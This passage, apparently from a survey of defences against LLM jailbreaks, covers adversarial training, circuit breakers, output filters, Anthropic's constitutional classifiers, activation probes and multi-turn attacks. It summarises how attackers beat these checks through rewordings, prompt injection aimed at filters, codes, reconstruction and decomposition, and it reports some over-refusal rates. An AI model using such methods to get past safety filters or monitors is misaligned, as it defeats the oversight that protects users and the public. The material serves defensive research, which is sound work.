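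Under the formula, the model would be protected against every disguise in *A*, but no developer can search all of them. In practice, the model trains against whatever one attack method finds. R2D2, an open model from 2024, was trained against GCG, which tunes strings of characters to break refusals. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), GCG succeeded against R2D2 in only 7.8% of cases, but another method, which writes its attacks in ordinary language, succeeded in 68.7%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewordings succeeded on 98% of requests, although R2D2 also answered 23% of the direct ones.

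OpenAI has since tried a much broader attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to attack while several others learn to resist it. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks, so the researchers added defenders with different weaknesses. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent commercial model.

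For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. Training pushes the attacker to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The researchers discard attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, since the attacker would learn little from the answer. They also discard attacks that are not plausible as conversations.

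Most of the training, and all of the published results, concerned prompt injection. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task they had left out of training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. In a smaller controlled experiment, models trained against an attacker that learned became more resistant on unseen tests than models trained against a fixed one.

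These results are good evidence that training a model against a varied, improving attacker can give it defences that generalise. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on them. A model can often reject an injected instruction because of where it came from, but to resist a jailbreak it must judge what the user is asking for.

### Refusals that last beyond the first words

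Other researchers have studied which part of the answer the training changes. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers made it begin each answer with a refusal phrase, that share fell to as low as 2.1%.

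A model can look safe after learning little more than how to open a refusal. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training on harmful answers, and found that they differed mainly over the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

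The usual training methods give a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so the grader has almost nothing to correct.

Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and report that this often improved resistance to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages similarly extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average measure of how strongly training suppressed the words of unsafe answers was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training. The model was also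 better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an answer. This kind of training does not need an example of every disguise for a request, because it acts on the harmful answer that the disguises have in common.

Circuit breakers take that idea further by changing the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. Zou and colleagues collected harmful answers, which should trigger the breaker, and harmless conversations, which should not. They then trained the model to reduce the following quantity:

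*c*₁ × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *c*₂ × ‖*b* − *b*′‖

Here *h* and *h*′ are the old and new representations of harmful text, and *b* and *b*′ are those of harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the model away from its old way of processing harmful text. The second term keeps its processing of harmless text unchanged. The weights *c*₁ and *c*₂ balance the two terms and shift towards preserving harmless behaviour as training continues. If the training works, a model that starts a harmful answer fails to continue it and produces a refusal or nonsense instead.

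On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's score on a conversation benchmark barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. The researchers had not trained on those attacks, so the defence seemed to transfer to new attacks in a way that R2D2 did not.

Stronger tests soon greatly weakened that impression. Zou and colleagues had reported a 9.6% success rate for an attack that directly alters the numbers representing the input. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to that type of attack. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot cannot attack it this way, and Schwinn cautions that the finding may not carry over to more realistic attacks. But the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, described in the previous section, also reached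 100% against circuit breakers.

### Teaching the model to reason about the rules

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, to consider the company's written policy as it reasons. In principle, a model that understands why a rule exists can apply it to a request worded in a way it has never seen. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in 2024, it reported large gains on its hardest jailbreak tests.

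Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewordings still succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% to o1-mini, as judged by GPT-4. In the summaries of their reasoning, the models often acknowledged that a request might be harmful but treated it as acceptable because it concerned history. Many of the answers gave general background rather than a detailed method, so they were less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest.

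A related approach trains the model to draft an answer privately and check it before replying. Harmful content may be easier to recognise in a draft than in a disguised request. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) compares this "answer-then-check" training with ordinary refusal training on the WildTeaming data. The answer-then-check model resisted several kinds of jailbreak better after 63,000 examples than the ordinary one did after 262,000, so the training method can evidently matter more than the number of examples. Answer-then-check training produced strong resistance even with 500 examples.

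### Is it the variety that helps?

Most of these projects changed the amount of data, its variety and the training method at the same time. A few newer studies vary the mixture of attacks more deliberately and then test the model on attacks that were not in its training data.

Two papers support training on varied jailbreaks. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, adding more types of jailbreak to the WildTeaming data improved resistance to two methods not used in training. *TRIDENT* (2025) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same harmful instructions, disguised either by a single tactic or by many. The versions trained on many tactics were the safest and also resisted some unfamiliar tactics. *TRIDENT* attributes this resistance to similarities between the unfamiliar tactics and those used in training.

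*AttentionSwitch* (2026), by contrast, suggests that training on a mixture of harmful requests adds little. It tests a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other. The defended model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when the only harmful examples were plain requests, and 96.58% when jailbreaks written by people and jailbreaks tuned by computer were added. It rejected 98.32% when the only harmful examples were the jailbreaks written by people. Whichever examples it had learned from, the model wrongly refused between 10% and 12% of requests on a test of excessive refusal.

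Results for guard models, the separate models that classify requests and answers, are also mixed. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more varied training reliably helped guard models detect some unfamiliar failures, such as scheming, but had little effect on detection of others or made it worse. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because a guard model does a different job from a model that refuses.

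Variety seems to help most when the new attack resembles those used in training, and to matter less when the training already teaches the model to respond to a request's harmful content rather than its wording. Consistency training aims to teach this directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes collecting between 830 and 1,330 cases in which a model refused a plain request but answered a disguised version. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions. In both, the model learns to treat the disguised request as it already treats the plain one. The developer still has to supply the disguises, so it remains a question whether the training transfers to new ones.

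### What GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate shows

The most recent commercial figures come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques but does not say how much each contributed.

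According to Astra's system card, OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts that attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI gives the same prompts to each model without its production filters. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, so a high score on those prompts would be evidence that Astra's refusal training transfers to attackers it was not trained against.

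The comparison with Sol favours Astra, because the prompts were chosen to defeat older models. OpenAI notes that those models should do badly on them. The prompts weren't chosen for their success against Astra, just as Samvelyan and colleagues' first attacks weren't aimed at the retrained Llama model. Sol's 59% therefore probably understates how well it would do on attacks chosen without regard to its weaknesses. Neither figure estimates how often a model refuses harmful requests in everyday use.

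A fixed test set also includes only one wording of each attack. If each wording had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the earlier formula would give an 83% chance that at least one of 20 wordings works. The real figure could be lower, because a model that firmly refuses one wording may refuse them all, but a patient attacker could still get through. A set of only harmful requests can't show whether a model has become too cautious. OpenAI tests that separately and reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

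OpenAI's multi-turn test uses adaptive attackers, and a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those it used in training. This is stronger evidence that the refusals carry over to unfamiliar attacks than the 91.5% figure is, although OpenAI designed both the training and the test.

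## How do output filters work, and how much do they stop?

An output filter checks the model's answer, so it does not need to recognise every way a user might disguise a request. On a large set of synthetic jailbreaks, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers still found a few techniques that worked, including universal jailbreaks.

### Why the answer can be easier to check

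The publisher of the children's quiz app could not write training examples for all 8,000 disguises of each question, but it could search every answer for the word "Ulaanbaatar" before showing it to the child. The search would find the name even in a story, a poem or a translation exercise, and an answer without the name would not help the child.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) gave three small open models a simple rule: never write the word "purple". After training with the better of two methods, all three models obeyed the rule on every ordinary test question. When the researchers added strings of characters tuned to make the models break the rule, the models obeyed it at most 3.5% of the time. Defences that worked on the input did little better. With three of them in place, the trained models obeyed the rule between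 0% and 37.5% of the time under the best attacks. A filter that blocked any output containing the word would have enforced the rule every time.

Nobody can list the words that make an answer harmful, so a real filter has to rely on a classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore separate defining harmful output from enforcing that definition. An output filter enforces its definition reliably, but the definition may be poor. When they used one benchmark's classifier as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers on an ordinary reading comprehension test.

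Output filters work best when the developer knows the exact text to block. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secret codes in a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them in rounds of ten attacks. An input check failed in the 39th round. A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

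That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers detected leaks by searching the answers for the same text that the filter blocked. A code written in an altered form would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

### Stopping an answer partway

Chatbots send their text piece by piece, so a filter that waits for the complete answer must either delay the whole answer or, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out, judge it after the user may have seen the harmful part. A streaming filter scores the answer repeatedly as it grows, and the system stops the model once the score reaches a set threshold.

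Even a simple word search can catch an answer too late. If the quiz app shows each letter as soon as the model writes it, the search finds "Ulaanbaatar" only when the final "r" arrives, after the child has already read the rest. The app could avoid this by holding back the latest few words, which would add a short delay.

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking whole sentences and releasing each one only after it passes. It argues that checking every token requires far more calls to the filter and leads to unstable decisions, because a fragment of a sentence often has no clear meaning. Longer pieces of text give the filter more context, but the user waits longer for each one.

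A streaming filter also has to judge an answer without seeing how it ends. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this leads filters to block sensitive but harmless answers and to miss jailbreaks. A chemistry lesson and a set of dangerous instructions can open with the same paragraph. Stopping both early would interrupt the student, but a filter that waits until the difference is clear may let through the part an attacker needs.

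*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that nearly every harmful answer in typical training data is harmful from its first token. A filter can therefore score well by judging only the request. It would then fail when the request looks innocent and the harm appears only later in the answer, which is when a developer most needs an output filter.

### Guard models and the bomb-making study

Many output filters are guard models. Some judge a complete exchange, while others check the answer as it is generated. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels each new token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

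*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) examined whether filters could prevent jailbreaks on one subject, bomb-making. Human graders counted an answer as harmful only if it gave accurate, specific details beyond what the user had supplied that were sufficient to build a lethal device. The attackers knew the filters' instructions and could see the probabilities behind each filter decision, which is more than an ordinary customer could see.

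The researchers tested two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard-2 and three classifiers from HarmBench, a set of standard jailbreak tests. They also built their own filter from GPT-4o, which read the request and the answer together and worked through a checklist. For each type of attack, they considered a filter broken if making it strict enough to catch every successful jailbreak they had found would also make it refuse more than 5% of harmless requests.

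| Filter | Known jailbreaks | Automated rewording | Innocently framed question | Prompt injection aimed at the filter | Tuned strings of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-2, short instructions | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| LlamaGuard-2, full instructions | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
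| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | Not tested |
| The researchers' own, GPT-4o | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All five existing filters stopped the known jailbreaks but failed against at least one new attack. The HarmBench filter based on GPT-4o, the most capable of the five, handled the innocently framed question well, but text containing instructions to the filter defeated it completely. A more capable filter is better at understanding harmful content, but also at following an attacker's instructions.

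The researchers' own filter missed only one of 321 known jailbreaks, but that one worked consistently. The filter's output was yes or no, with no threshold to lower, so the only way to catch that jailbreak was to refuse everything, which is why the table shows 100%. In an online challenge, members of the public made more than 3,000 attempts, six of which succeeded. At NeurIPS, Wang and colleagues described existing defences as "inadequate" even for this narrow subject.

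A filter failed this test if a single reliable jailbreak got past it, so the results give little idea of how much work each filter would cause an attacker. The study tested general-purpose classifiers and a general model with careful instructions, but not a filter trained at length on one dangerous subject. Sharma and colleagues trained filters that way a few months later.

### Training a filter from written rules

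Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to block and what to allow. In Sharma and colleagues' example, the list allows recipes for mustard but blocks recipes for mustard gas. A helpful-only model writes requests covering each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers vary the remaining examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They can extend the filter to a new threat by changing the list and generating new examples, without collecting real conversations.

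The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones, because a filter trained without harmless examples may learn to react to any mention of chemicals. Including these examples made the classifiers over 40% more robust at the same false-positive rate.

The first system used two classifiers. The input classifier examined the request and also blocked attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier examined only the answer. After each token, it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful.

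In use, the highest score so far decides what happens, because the system cannot resume an answer once it has stopped it. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, since only one token in each answer then gives the classifier anything to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one method to the other:

*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) × *s*ₜ + *ω* × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the classifier's score after token *t*, and *p*ₜ is the value that training compares with the correct label. The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, then *p*ₜ at the third token is 0.2 at the start of training, 0.45 when *ω* is 0.5, and 0.7 at the end.

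### Two systems and two sets of results

The main results of the 2025 paper come from two versions. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten test questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, based on usage logs and surveys, and nobody found one. One report seemed to succeed because a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

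The prototype achieved this by being extremely strict. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which is too much for a commercial product. The 3,000 hours of testing are good evidence that a classifier can resist skilled attackers for a long time, but not that it can do so while refusing few enough requests to be usable.

The second version was much more practical. It covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with it took 23.7% more compute. Another version of the new design covered the prototype's wider range of weapons and refused about 1.74% of traffic.

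The output classifier provided only part of the protection. About 14% of a sample of attacks from the bounty programme succeeded against the model with refusal training alone. Adding the prototype's input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding its output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest.

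The practical system usually stopped harmful answers in time. When the researchers cut blocked answers off at the token where the classifier would have intervened, 117 of the 10,000 attempts (1.17%) had already produced harmful content. These are in addition to the attacks the system missed entirely. The classifiers also produced many more false positives on difficult questions, flagging 1.5% of chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a set of PhD-level science questions.

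### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version designed to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 combined hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies included codes, role play, replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, and prompt injection.

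As in the bounty programme, the conditions favoured the attackers, who learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Even so, attackers found a universal jailbreak within a week of Anthropic opening the system to a few hundred people.

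The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticised the original bounty for counting only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is worth much less to someone who needs many correct answers in a row. They illustrate this with a project of 50 steps. With an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step with a probability of 95%. With the filters, the attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and partial detail for the other 40%, as the best tester did, and partial detail gives only a 50% chance of success:

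0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% per step

The chance of completing all 50 steps is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) without the filters and about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰) with them, so the filters make success roughly 36,000 times less likely.

The calculation assumes that one failed step ends the project, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real novice could recover from some mistakes by asking again. If the attacker could notice each failure and retry that step once, the chance of success would be about 88% without the filters and 6.6% with them, so the filters would make success only about 13 times less likely. Willison's objection is therefore strongest where an attacker can easily tell that a step has failed, such as when a program doesn't run.

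### Answers that look harmless on their own

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the separate classifiers. In what Cunningham and colleagues call reconstruction attacks, the user splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, for example with the code words mentioned earlier. Some of these answers make sense only to someone who has also read the request.

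The quiz app has the same weakness. Suppose the child numbers ten cities and asks for a story in which the traveller's seat number is the one assigned to Mongolia's capital. The app writes, "She sat down in seat 7." Checking that sentence alone could not reveal anything wrong, but checking it against the child's list could reveal that 7 stands for Ulaanbaatar.

An exchange classifier makes this kind of comparison. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training. Reconstruction attacks often became easier to detect once the model began to answer, because the way the pieces came together resembled codes the classifier could already block.

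In human testing, the exchange classifier's rate of serious vulnerabilities was less than half that of the older two-classifier system. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier system, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to check the answers as well as the requests.

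### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a capable classifier on all of them wastes compute. A cascade, like OpenAI's two-tier scan described earlier, runs a small classifier on everything and a larger one only on what the first flags. Anthropic's first classifier checks for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's checks for certain subjects. The first classifier can produce many false positives because it does not refuse anything itself. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which a check inside the protected model passes flagged content to a separate model that reasons about it.

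In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on 100 exchanges takes 100 units of compute, the two-stage system takes about 43 units, 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but newer models and more efficient software contributed to that saving. The updated second-stage classifier alone used a third of the compute of the one it replaced.

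An attack that the first classifier doesn't flag never reaches the second. The researchers tried to prevent this by setting the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier testing. That gives less assurance about attacks unlike those.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is cheaper still because it uses the activations that the protected model has already computed in order to write its answer. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

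*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

The vector *ψ*ₜ holds the activations at token *t*, *W* holds the weights, and *b* is a constant. A standard function, *σ*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score *z* into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 3 becomes about 95%. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

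A raw score can jump at a single suspicious word, so in training the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose 15 of them score −2 and one scores 8. On its own, the high score would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of −1.4 means about 20%. A passage that scores 3 throughout gets about 95%. In use, the system keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, so it has to store only one number.

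Training a probe is harder than this suggests, because each label covers a whole exchange. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which goes on to give harmful help. Ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and would push the probe towards a useless 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the errors:

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × error(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) ÷ Σₖ exp(*z̄*ₖ/*τ*)

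The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score. The error is a standard measure of how far the probability is from the label. The setting *τ*, which the researchers fixed at 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores.

If a harmful exchange has just two positions, an innocent opening that scores −3 and a harmful passage that scores 3, their weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. The probe therefore gets almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring position. This suits a streaming filter, because a single false alarm cuts off the whole answer. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most.

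The best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testing. It outperformed the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its mistakes tended to differ from those of the separate classifiers, so combining it with one of them worked better than combining two of them.

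Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its output. These results are only weak evidence for that, because the test replayed old jailbreaks instead of using attacks adapted to the probe. The researchers also used the same test data to choose the best mixture of probe and classifier, which may have slightly inflated the combination's measured performance.

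### The final system

The version that Anthropic built for commercial use puts the probe first. The probe checks every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier's strong score for "harmless" outweighs the probe's score for "harmful". If the classifier had given −2, the final score would have been 0.2. Whether the system blocks either answer depends on its threshold.

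Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Found per thousand queries | 95% interval | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
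| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to the first row and cover only the filters. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

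Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system, while the first row shows a newer implementation of the same design, which refused 0.073%. The final system refused about a third less than this newer implementation and slightly more than the two systems in between. The large reduction in computation is therefore better established than a large reduction in refusals.

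### Are the newer systems really harder to break?

The number of vulnerabilities found would vary by chance even if a programme were repeated under identical conditions. If testers find them independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 13 is then compatible with a true average from about 6.9 to 22.2, and a count of 1 with one from about 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table, and all four overlap.

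Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ in strength, so it helps to compare them directly. Of the queries testers sent to the first and last systems, 22% went to the last. If the two were equally easy to break, the last system would account for no more than one of the 14 discoveries about 15% of the time by chance. On these counts alone, the last system may be no harder to break than the first.

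The case for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat better. The three newer systems all use one, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the older and newer systems had the same rate of vulnerabilities per query, the older system would account for 13 or more of the 21 discoveries about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the request and answer together helps. It would be stronger if the comparison had been planned before the results were known.

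The four systems also did not all guard the same model. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics. Better rewards and more information should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the newer systems may be stronger than their counts suggest, though the new questions could have made vulnerabilities easier or harder to find. One skilled person can find several vulnerabilities, so the discoveries may not be independent, in which case the true intervals are wider.

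The universal jailbreaks mentioned earlier, which experts found outside the bounty programme, worked against the two-stage cascade. They are more informative than any of these rates because they show that a low rate in the programme reflects who took part as well as how strong the filter was. Only one vulnerability was found in the final system in 198,000 queries, but that does not rule out a similar result. An automated attack, described in the section on rate limits and bans, later beat these classifiers.

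### Probes for other subjects

Other companies now use probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) acknowledges a team that added them to Google's commercial Gemini systems. The hardest recent test is in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. Unlike a purely linear probe, theirs carries a small memory from token to token, so each score can also reflect earlier parts of the conversation. They used the weighted loss from Cunningham and colleagues but changed the labels, using a language model to divide each conversation into requests, actions and explanations and label each piece. The probe could then learn that a harmful request may lead to a harmless refusal,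 which addresses the problem of filters that check only the request.

The researchers set the probe to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. At that setting it caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new conversations, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's text generation by 0.6% when serving 64 users at once.

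They also replayed attacks that testers at the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Beam. Counting flagged attacks as blocked reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the testers had not been trying to get past the probe, so this was again a test on fixed attacks. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any time before the end of the response, even if some harmful help had already appeared.

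## Can moderating whole conversations stop requests spread over many turns?

Moderating a whole conversation catches many attacks that checking each message separately would miss, as long as the attacker stays in that conversation. An attacker who starts a new conversation for each part of a harmful task leaves less evidence in each one. Monitors that connect conversations recover some of that evidence, but only if they connect the ones that belong to the same task.

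### How harmless messages add up

Checking one exchange at a time is not enough when an attack takes many exchanges. In gradual escalation, the attacker asks for slightly more each time. A child using the quiz app might ask for a fact about Mongolia's capital, then for a rhyme about the city, then for a rhyme that includes its name. The final answer breaks the app's rule, so an output filter could still catch it.

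A harmful answer can be harder to detect when its meaning depends on a message from earlier in the conversation. In the trick with the numbered cities, the child could send the list in the first message and ask for the story in the tenth. "She sat down in seat 7" would then look harmless even to a checker that also read the request for the story, because it would need the first message to understand the line.

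When a user splits a harmful request into smaller ones (decomposition), the conversation may contain no harmful answer. Suppose the app allows hints of up to three letters. A child could ask for "Ulaanbaatar" two or three letters at a time and have the whole name after five hints, even though the app never writes it out in full.

Attackers have already used decomposition against a commercial AI system. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case reported by Anthropic in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty victims. The attackers' software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

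### Do extra turns help attackers?

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. All four defences changed the model itself rather than adding a separate filter. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes. The researchers compared the human attacks with six automated attacks that used a single message.

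| Defence | People, many turns | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0%, in its developers' own tests | 0%, in its developers' own tests |

The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. The results showed serious weaknesses in defences that had looked nearly perfect. But they don't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the attackers were also people instead of programs. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing human and automated attacks.

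Cisco, a networking and security company, has run single-turn and multi-turn tests on much newer models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gave success rates of up to 88%. That figure may come from a broader Cisco report published in May, in which the highest rate was 88.3%. That rate was for a version of xAI's Grok and covered many kinds of harm, so it does not show how often the three chatbots gave information about biological weapons.

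In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models. They also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations, adapting their approach to the model's replies. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product would have.

| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
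| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A low single-turn rate did not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. But all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the longer conversations, which suggests that extra turns don't always help the attacker. The single prompts and the conversations were different attacks, so part of each gap probably reflects how hard those particular attacks were to resist. Cisco's earlier tests of models with published weights also found high multi-turn rates, from 25.86% for Google's model to 92.78% for Mistral's, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

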